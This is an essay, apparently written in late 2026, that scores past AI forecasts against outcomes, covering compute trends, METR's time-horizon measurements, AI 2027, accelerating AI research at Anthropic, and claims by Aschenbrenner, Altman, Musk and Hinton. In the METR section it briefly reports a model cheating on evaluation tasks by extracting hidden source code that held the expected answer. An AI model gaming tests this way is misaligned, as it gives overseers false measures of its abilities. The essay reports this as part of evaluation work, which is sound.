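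| Leading models, 2010 to mid-2020 | 6.9 times | 7 × 10^25 | 3.5 times too high |
| All notable models, 2010 to mid-2020 | 3.2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 2.5 times too low |
| Doubling every two years, close to the standstill | 1.4 times | 8 × 10^23 | 25 times too low |

The two middle rates, which use ten years of data and many models, did much better than the two based on a short period around one outlier. The comparison slightly overstates the accuracy of the middle rates, because Epoch AI calculated them in 2024 and could choose which models counted as leading. Lyzhov reported the slowdown without predicting that it would last, so nobody is known to have made the forecast in the last row.

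Lohn and Musser were right that the trend of training compute doubling every 3.4 months was unaffordable, but they concluded too much from this. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on more compute, and advised governments to concentrate on attracting talented researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. In the following two years, developers used about 70 times GPT-3's compute for GPT-4 and more than 150 times for Google's Gemini Ultra. Compute was still growing fast, at four times a year instead of the earlier eleven.

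### From larger models to longer reasoning, 2024 and 2025

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then put more effort into later stages, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting reasoning models work through each problem at length before answering.

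If OpenAI had kept using roughly 100 times more compute for each new GPT, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. That estimate covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company was not short of computing power overall.

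Whether the largest runs slowed across the industry as a whole is less clear. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 25 times its figure for GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, which works out to growth of almost exactly four times a year. But Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in early 2026 that no run had exceeded GPT-4.5's, though they stressed their uncertainty. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in mid-2026, by which time the old pace would have produced a run of about 2 × 10^27 operations. Developers now disclose so little that a larger run could have gone unnoticed.

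Pre-training was still working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tested this using eight Llama 3 models that differed mostly in size and that Meta released within eight months.

The essay extended the trend across those models to GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and found that GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as expected. But developers had found cheaper ways to get the same gains. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

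Meanwhile, AI's measured abilities began to improve faster. Tech Jacks Solutions reports an Epoch AI analysis in which the best score on Epoch's capability index rose by 8.2 points a year before early 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. Extending the earlier trend for two years would have given a gain of 16 points instead of 31. Reasoning models probably explain much of the acceleration, but its estimated start is several months before the first of them appeared, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed.

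People who announced a plateau often claimed both that gains from pre-training were running out and that AI would stop improving. Ilya Sutskever told a conference in December 2024 that pre-training as we know it would end, because computing power was growing and the supply of text on the internet was not. He suggested agents, synthetic training data and more computation at the time of use as possible successors. He was right about where developers would look for gains, though the cost of pre-training seems to have mattered at least as much as the supply of text. Those who concluded from the same evidence that AI would stop improving were wrong within months.

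People who expected each GPT to use 100 times more training compute than the last were right that models would keep improving, but their compute forecast failed at GPT-5. Sam Altman's claim in November 2024 that there was "no wall" fits what happened, but he gave no quantity or date, so the claim could hardly have failed. Epoch AI made a more testable prediction that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once the company had learned to scale up the later stages of training.

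### How fast computing capacity is growing in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate for three years would have been for 216-fold growth, about 14 times too high. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

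Epoch AI also estimates growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two figures don't conflict, because this one covers all the chips in use instead of each quarter's additions and includes the surge of 2023.

A trend forecast also depends on the unit it measures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the number of operations per second grew only 2.6-fold. Running an agent also depends on a chip's memory and on how quickly chips exchange data, and in newer chips both have improved more than operations per second. A forecaster who counted only operations would have underestimated how many agents the world's chips could run.

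The leading developers' compute has been growing faster than total AI compute. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute still goes to other uses, so the leading developers can keep this up for a while, but their share can't pass 100%. If training compute grows fivefold a year and new capacity 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that capacity doubles every year. Starting from 1%, it would reach 100% in less than seven years.

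Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but this source of growth will also run out, possibly around 2027 according to Epoch AI. If that third is measured on a logarithmic scale, a fivefold yearly increase would then fall to about 2.9-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

Carey's arithmetic also applies to the whole industry. Epoch AI puts investment in AI infrastructure at nearly $1 trillion a year. If capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and computing per dollar doubles every two to four years, yearly spending would reach $10 trillion, about a third of the US economy, in three or four years. Growth in capacity will therefore probably slow before 2030, unless chips get cheaper much faster or AI greatly enlarges the economy.

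### Limits and new methods

| Break | Before | After | Main cause | Extending the old line was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed, 2004 | doubled every 2 years | less than one doubling in 20 years | heat | too high |
| Training compute, about 2010 | doubled every 21 months | every 5.6 months | deep learning on graphics chips | too low |
| Largest training runs, about 2018 | doubled every 3.4 months | about every 6 months | cost, and an outlier in the data | too high |
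| Capability index, 2024 | 8.2 points a year | 15.5 points a year | probably reasoning models | too low |
| New chip capacity, 2024 | sixfold a year | 2.5-fold a year | end of a buying surge | too high |

Gelsinger, Carey, and Lohn and Musser calculated the limits set by heat and money in advance. Both limits made forecasts that extended the old trend too high. The two upward breaks came from new methods. Some researchers expected the methods, but nobody is known to have published the new slope beforehand. The Chinchilla result was also a new method, but it made forecasts of model size too high, so new methods don't always raise a trend.

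*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* counts only two kinks in the history of AI, both upward, in training compute around 2010 and in METR's time horizons around 2024. Leaving out the 2018 slowdown makes it look as if trends only break towards faster progress. Five breaks are too few to show which direction is more common, especially as they are all cases where a trend failed.

Even a correct calculation of a limit gives only the latest date at which a trend can end. Carey calculated that the 3.4-month trend could continue for at least three and a half more years, but it was already ending when he wrote. The calculation also doesn't show what developers will do next. When clock speeds stalled, they used more processors, and when larger pre-training runs became poor value, they turned to reinforcement learning. A forecast of computing per dollar would have been better than the roadmap's forecast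 of clock speed, because engineers had more than one way to improve computing per dollar.

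## Task-length doubling and the forecasts built on it, 2025 and 2026

METR's time horizon, one of the most widely shared trends in AI forecasting, also steepened in 2024. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's introduction to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. It appeals partly because anyone can use the latest time horizon and the doubling time to make a forecast for any date. But estimates of the doubling time have ranged from less than three months to seven, so forecasters still have to choose one.

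### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so one very slow person has little effect. Each AI attempts every task six times, and people review any runs in which it may have cheated.

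Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed summarising an AI's results as a single length of task. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, H is the time horizon and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%. If k is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as H, and 20% on tasks four times as long as H.

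The 50% chance is an average over tasks of similar length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR chose task length as its measure because AI agents seemed to struggle more with carrying out long series of actions than with any single step. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the models of the time succeeded on almost every task that took people less than four minutes, but on fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours.

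Finally, METR plots the record-setting models against their release dates and fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale. These are some of its estimates on the 228 tasks it adopted in January 2026:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
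| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR reported a doubling time of about seven months. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the figure for the whole period stayed the same, but the more recent trends were steeper:

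| Models fitted | Original 170 tasks | New 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks made the recent trends steeper even though the models had not changed. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The choice of starting year affected forecasts more than the change of tasks did. On the new tasks, a trend starting in 2019 implies that the time horizon will grow nearly fourfold in a year, while a trend starting in 2024 implies 17-fold growth.

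In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements again, with tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months (110 days). That is shorter than January's figure for models since 2023 but longer than its figure for models since 2024, so it doesn't clearly show that growth sped up during the year.

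Early in 2026 the essay *METR Time Horizons* calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. This suggests that growth hasn't slowed, so the forecast will be right only if growth slows in 2027.

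An earlier expectation of a sudden jump also proved wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled finding reasonably good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no large jump. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later.

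Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for an AI could explain some of the steepening. The time horizon rose through that whole range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so those doublings were unusually easy. But the horizon then rose from one hour to 5.3 hours in nine months, so it was still doubling about every 3.7 months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several other measures, including its capability index, began rising faster at about the same time. But the tests mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

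### Cotra's forecast for 2026

When Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, the record was 4.8 hours, set by Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. That model had come out about 13.2 months before the end of 2026, so a steady trend gave

forecast in hours = 4.8 × 2^(13.2 / doubling time in months)

Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Taking that as 40 hours gives these provisional scores:

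| Forecast | Doubling time | Hours at end of 2026 | Compared with 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 | 7 months | 18 | 2.2 times too low |
| Cotra's median | none stated | 24 | 1.7 times too low |
| Trend since 2023, original tasks | 5.4 months | 26 | 1.5 times too low |
| Trend since 2023, new tasks | 4.3 months | 40 | about right |
| Trend since 2024, original tasks | 3.6 months | 61 | 1.5 times too high |
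| Trend since 2024, new tasks | 2.9 months | 113 | 2.8 times too high |

The year isn't over, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since GPT-6 Astra. By 31 December, the forecasts above 40 hours may therefore look better, and those below 40 hours may look worse. METR also measured the outcome on different tasks from the ones Cotra had in mind.

Cotra's judgement improved on the long-run trend. She raised its forecast from 18 hours to 24, which covered about a third of the distance to 40 on a logarithmic scale. But METR's data already supported a forecast of 61 hours if the trend line started in 2024, and she had no rule for choosing between that and 18. She gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours.

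Cotra also based her early verdict that her forecast was too low on results for individual tasks. METR's set included 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In March she guessed that by December AI would have a time horizon of more than 100 hours on such tasks, if anyone could still measure it. That now looks about 2.5 times too high, although new models could still narrow the gap.

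Cotra based the higher number partly on an argument about long tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, because each action depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and people usually do so. If most year-long projects are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep going on a project of any size. The time horizon would then grow faster than exponentially. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months, and people do better when they understand the whole project.

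She also gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2026. This had not happened by early December. If it doesn't happen by the end of the month, the forecast will get a very good Brier score of 0.01.

### Few long tasks and uncertain times

The time horizon is least reliable for the best models, which matter most to forecasters. Only 31 of the 228 tasks adopted in January were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Even so, adding more long tasks lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

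The improvement didn't last long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, describes the new task set as already nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. The tasks added in November raised METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, but according to Faisal, most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates too.

*How to game the METR plot* raised a similar objection to the earlier results. Only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the models of 2025, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's score. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity exercises, and a developer could improve its result by training on hacking contests. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but a weaker objection to the trend, because developers would have to find another such trick every few months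 to sustain it.

Another problem is that METR averages only the successful human attempts. If several people gave up on a task, it was probably harder than the successful times suggest. When ErnestScribbler allowed for those failures, the time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 47% error in their level changes the forecast date by only two months. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the doubling time would also be wrong, but this possibility remains untested.

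METR (2026) could hardly place GPT-5.6 Sol on the chart because the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

### Work without an automatic mark

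A larger objection is that METR's main tasks leave out the work that is hardest to mark. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

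METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But there are too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

Time horizons are much shorter in developers' own records than on METR's chart. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the work their employees give it. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam used the same models' results on other benchmarks to estimate their time horizons on METR's tasks, which were 33 and 41 times as long. The time horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long.

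One reply is that some of the work employees give to AI may be impossible, for example because a file is missing. This would greatly shorten an 80% time horizon. In the formula for METR's curve, with k equal to 1, the 80% horizon is normally a quarter of the 50% one. If 10% of tasks are impossible at any length, it falls to an eighth. If 19% are impossible, it falls to an eightieth, which would account for a 20-fold gap.

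But a constant share of impossible tasks would lower the whole line without flattening it. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is more serious evidence against the forecasts, though it covers only four months at one company.

Other tests of real work also show a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. One of METR's *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. In a METR experiment in early 2025, when time horizons were around an hour, AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers. METR thinks more recent models speed them up, but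 it can no longer measure this reliably because some developers refuse to work without AI on the tasks where it helps most.

This evidence is consistent with METR's measurements, since METR has always said that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. Forecasting when work will be automated requires knowing whether the gap between the tests and real work will stay the same, and Naam's comparison suggests that it may be widening.

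### *AI 2027* and trends that speed up

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast to use the time horizon. In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and far surpasses people at everything by the end of that year. *AI 2027* extrapolated the time horizon by assuming that its doubling time would keep shrinking.

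That assumption has a large effect. Suppose the next doubling takes T months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

months, which is always less than 10T. If T is 4.3 months, the time horizon becomes infinite within 43 months, whatever its level today. Here is how long it would take to get from five hours to about 20,000, or roughly ten years of work for one person:

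| Assumption | Time for 12 doublings |
|---|---|
| Steady, 7 months each | 7 years |
| Steady, 4.3 months each | 4.3 years |
| 4.3 months, then 10% less each time | 2.6 years |

An infinite time horizon could make sense. It would mean that AI could do tasks of any length at least half the time, as Cotra's argument about dividing up projects would allow. But the data hardly supports a particular rate at which doubling times shrink. The hyperbola that fitted METR's early results poorly also becomes infinite at a fixed date. A single change in slope fits the steepening since then about as well as continuous acceleration does, and the two lead to very different dates.

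In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded progress at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. By August, their grade had risen to between 70% and 90%. The scenario allowed 23 months from publication to the superhuman programmer. At 65% of the predicted pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive in about March 2028, and at 70% to 90%, between June 2027 and January 2028.

The team had meanwhile built the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI speeds up the research that improves it. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published a simpler version with eight parameters. It predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Lifland used his judgement to move his own forecast later than the AI Futures Model's.

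### Anthropic's progress doubles in pace

Several of the forecasts made in November 2026 relied on Epoch AI's capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how steeply scores rise. The units have no natural meaning, so a gain of ten points can't be converted directly into hours of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

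Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it hasn't released. METR had unusually good access to the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and 1.9 times on Anthropic's index alone. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

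Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests another reading of the published chart, in which a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models was followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models on the chart, one could argue for the jump without any lasting change in slope. Including the internal models makes a lasting acceleration hard to deny.

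Few people had predicted a change this large. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's estimate, published six weeks before METR's report, was at least 1.5 times. After considering a jump in 2025 that did not happen, Greenblatt underestimated the acceleration a year later.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Effective compute grows through both training compute and better algorithms, and AI researchers mainly improve the algorithms. If the two had contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times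 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration.

She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If only labour increases, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Since the easiest discoveries are also running out faster, she raises her estimate to about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff report informally that AI speeds up their work about 12-fold. The similarity is encouraging, but the figures come from a rough model and from people's impressions of their own productivity.

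### New dates in November 2026

METR's estimate conflicted with the AI Futures Model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the team, had given an even chance of this before 2029. They based the new forecast on several methods:

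| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

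Lifland's decision to move the model's date later now looks like a mistake, because the model had already underestimated the acceleration. This verdict is provisional, since no superhuman AI researcher exists yet and the methods in the table are not independent. They rely heavily on METR's estimate or on other data from Anthropic, so an error in either could affect several of the dates at once. The team also published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes.

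Models have improved more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted, but Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true if AI became useful to researchers at a lower level of general ability than the scenario assumed.

Tom Davidson, who had extended Bio Anchors in 2023, accepted the earlier dates for automated research but was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) points out that a twofold speed-up without a matching increase in computing power is evidence against economists who thought a shortage of computing power would prevent any such gain. But the shortage could still matter later, when AI supplies far more research labour and all of it competes for the same chips.

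## Whether citing a curve separates forecasting from promotion

People with something to gain have made forecasts of both kinds. If citing a curve separated forecasting from promotion, claims built on a measured trend should have turned out clearly better than confident claims without one. Some well-known cases show a more mixed picture:

| Forecast | Measured trend? | Accurate by December 2026? |
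|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: effective compute grows tenfold a year to 2027 | yes | roughly, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Aschenbrenner: AI can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | for the inputs only | not yet due |
| Altman: a given level of AI gets ten times cheaper each year | yes, loosely | depends on the models compared |
| Musk: robotaxis for half the US population by the end of 2025 | no | no |
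| Hinton: AI beats radiologists within five or ten years | no | for some tasks at most |
| Brooks: no driverless taxis in 50 big US cities before 2028 | no | almost certainly |
| Brooks: no driverless taxi with free choice of stops before 2032 | no | no, on the usual definition |

The table contains famous cases chosen to cover different combinations, so counting its rows can't show how often either kind of forecast succeeds. It also leaves out several curve-based forecasts that clearly failed. For example, Greg Brockman of OpenAI expected training compute to keep doubling every 3.4 months for five years, and Kurzweil expected brain-scale computing for $1,000 by 2019. Kurzweil later graded himself far more generously than others did.

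### From straight lines to an AI researcher

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He therefore had a financial interest in persuading people that AGI was close.

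In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute was growing about 3.2-fold a year and that better algorithms were multiplying its effect by the same factor. Together, these would increase effective compute tenfold a year. He expected it to reach about 100,000 times GPT-4's level by the end of 2027. Tenfold annual growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives about 60,000 times, which is roughly consistent with his forecast.

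The compute trend has stayed accurate to within a factor of two. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, it implies a largest training run of about 3 × 10^26 operations in July 2025 and 9 × 10^26 in mid-2026. The largest known run on both dates was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, so the forecast was too low on the first date and too high on the second.

Aschenbrenner's figure for algorithmic efficiency is harder to test. It matches the threefold yearly gain that Alexander used to correct Bio Anchors, but Aschenbrenner took it from Epoch AI's research, so the agreement isn't independent. He also noted that the leading companies had stopped publishing their efficiency gains. Still, he made a better choice than Cotra, who started from an older study of image classifiers and then lowered its rate.

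Aschenbrenner's claim about AI researchers needed much more than these two trends. He wrote that believing it "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph", but the lines on his graph showed effective compute. To get from compute to a researcher, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school child and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of the same size to reach expert level. He admitted that the comparison was highly imperfect. Nobody has measured whether the gap between a high-school student and a researcher is as large as the one between a preschooler and a high-school student, and it could be several times larger or smaller.

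He also relied on "unhobbling", his word for changes, such as adding tools and step-by-step reasoning, that let a model make better use of abilities it already has. He expected these changes to turn chatbots into agents that could work like remote employees. The graph of effective compute didn't include unhobbling, so this part of the forecast came from judgement.

That judgement was good in several ways. By late 2026 AI agents could finish some tasks that take a person a week. Aschenbrenner had also expected models to master GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, within a generation or two, and they did. But models still fell short of what Epoch AI expects of its employees. The deadline for the claim about AI researchers is about 13 months away. If it comes true, Aschenbrenner will deserve credit for his judgement about the milestone, since someone else could have used the same trends to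 predict a different date.

His most clearly wrong forecast was not based on a curve. He expected openly available models to fade as companies kept their best methods secret, but by mid-2026 the best of them were only about three to six months behind the leading private models. One could defend the narrower claim that the very best models would stay private, but his argument for locking down AI companies' secrets depended on the broader one.

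### Altman's price curve

Sam Altman, whose company has to raise enormous sums for computing power, made the economic case for that spending in February 2025. His *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025) begins with the claim that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He added that developers could apparently spend any amount and keep getting predictable gains, because scaling laws had held over many orders of magnitude.

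Those laws predict loss rather than intelligence, which has no agreed unit, so nobody can check the claim as he worded it. Taken literally, it also implies sharply diminishing returns, because each equal step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. Continued spending would pay if each step were worth 20 times as much as the last, but developers would eventually lose money if each were worth only five times as much.

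In his third observation, Altman argued that the value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he saw no reason for the exponential growth in investment to stop soon, as Global CIO's *OpenAI CEO* reports. The case for investing depends on this claim about value, but he gave no measurements to support it.

Altman's second observation is the easiest to test. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, compared with a doubling every 18 months under Moore's law. His example was a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Aschenbrenner had compared the same two models a few months earlier and found only a four- to sixfold fall, depending on whether the tokens were input or output.

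| Compared with GPT-4 at its release | Total fall in price | Yearly fall, over about 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Aschenbrenner's figures | 4 to 6 times | 3 to 4 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Aschenbrenner's figures | 57 to 85 times | 25 to 35 times |
| GPT-4o, Altman's figure | 150 times | 55 times |

Altman may have been thinking of GPT-4o mini, a smaller and much cheaper model. Aschenbrenner rated Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as at or slightly below GPT-4's level. The yearly rate therefore depends mostly on which models count as equally good, and tenfold is somewhere in the middle of the range. All of these rates are faster than Moore's law, so Altman was right about the direction. But anyone who treats tenfold as a measured constant is relying on his choice of which models to compare.

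### Robotaxis and radiologists

In July 2025 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's robotaxi network would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate" and be available to half the US population by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). The service was about a month old, so he was describing a growth curve when there was hardly any growth to measure.

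He missed his other targets for 2025 too. In October he said the service would have 500 vehicles in Austin by the end of the year, but in November he said instead that the fleet would double, which would have meant about 60. He also wanted to expand to six more cities, including Phoenix, Miami and Las Vegas, but none of them had the service by the end of the year (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*).

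By July 2026 Tesla's robotaxi service had reached only a handful of cities in Texas and Florida. Customers had travelled 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car, compared with more than 220 million driverless miles for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, by the end of March. Tesla began using its purpose-built Cybercab in Austin on 3 September, and by the end of that month its driverless total was about 2 million miles, according to Su's report for Tencent News, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”* (2026). In October Tesla planned to extend the Cybercab service to Dallas in November (EconoTimes, *Tesla Reports Four-Year High in Passenger-Vehicle Backlog; Cites Battery Limits*, 2026).

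Musk had an obvious reason to sound confident, because investors were rewarding optimism. Tesla's shares traded at more than 166 times its expected yearly earnings because investors expected robotaxis and humanoid robots to become its main business. When he and his executives took a more guarded tone in July 2026, Tesla lost more than $140 billion in market value the next day. This doesn't prove that he disbelieved his own forecasts.

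Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists combined a forecast with advice. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates the two. Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would read medical images better than radiologists, but his conclusion that hospitals should stop training them depended on much else. He also allowed more time for his forecast than many retellings suggest. The New Republic quotes him as saying that this would obviously happen within five years, but that it "might be 10".

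Those ten years have now passed. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes how AI can detect abnormalities, measure tumours and draft preliminary interpretations. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, clinics found 29% more cancers without more false alarms when AI read the mammograms first, according to *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026). That supports a version of Hinton's forecast for one kind of scan. But Gans, drawing on an analysis by Deena Mousa, notes that most radiology models detect a single condition in a single type of image.

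Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. The number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years and there is still a shortage, according to an economist who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Radiologists' average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. In November 2026, health systems were still struggling to staff the imaging teams that work with radiologists (Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*).

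Citing a curve would probably not have corrected Hinton's forecast about radiologists. He could have plotted the accuracy of image-reading programs, extended the trend correctly, and still given the same advice. His mistake was to infer the end of a job from measured performance, and the programs' accuracy is weak evidence for that. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Radiologists' caseloads also rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made scans faster and cheaper.

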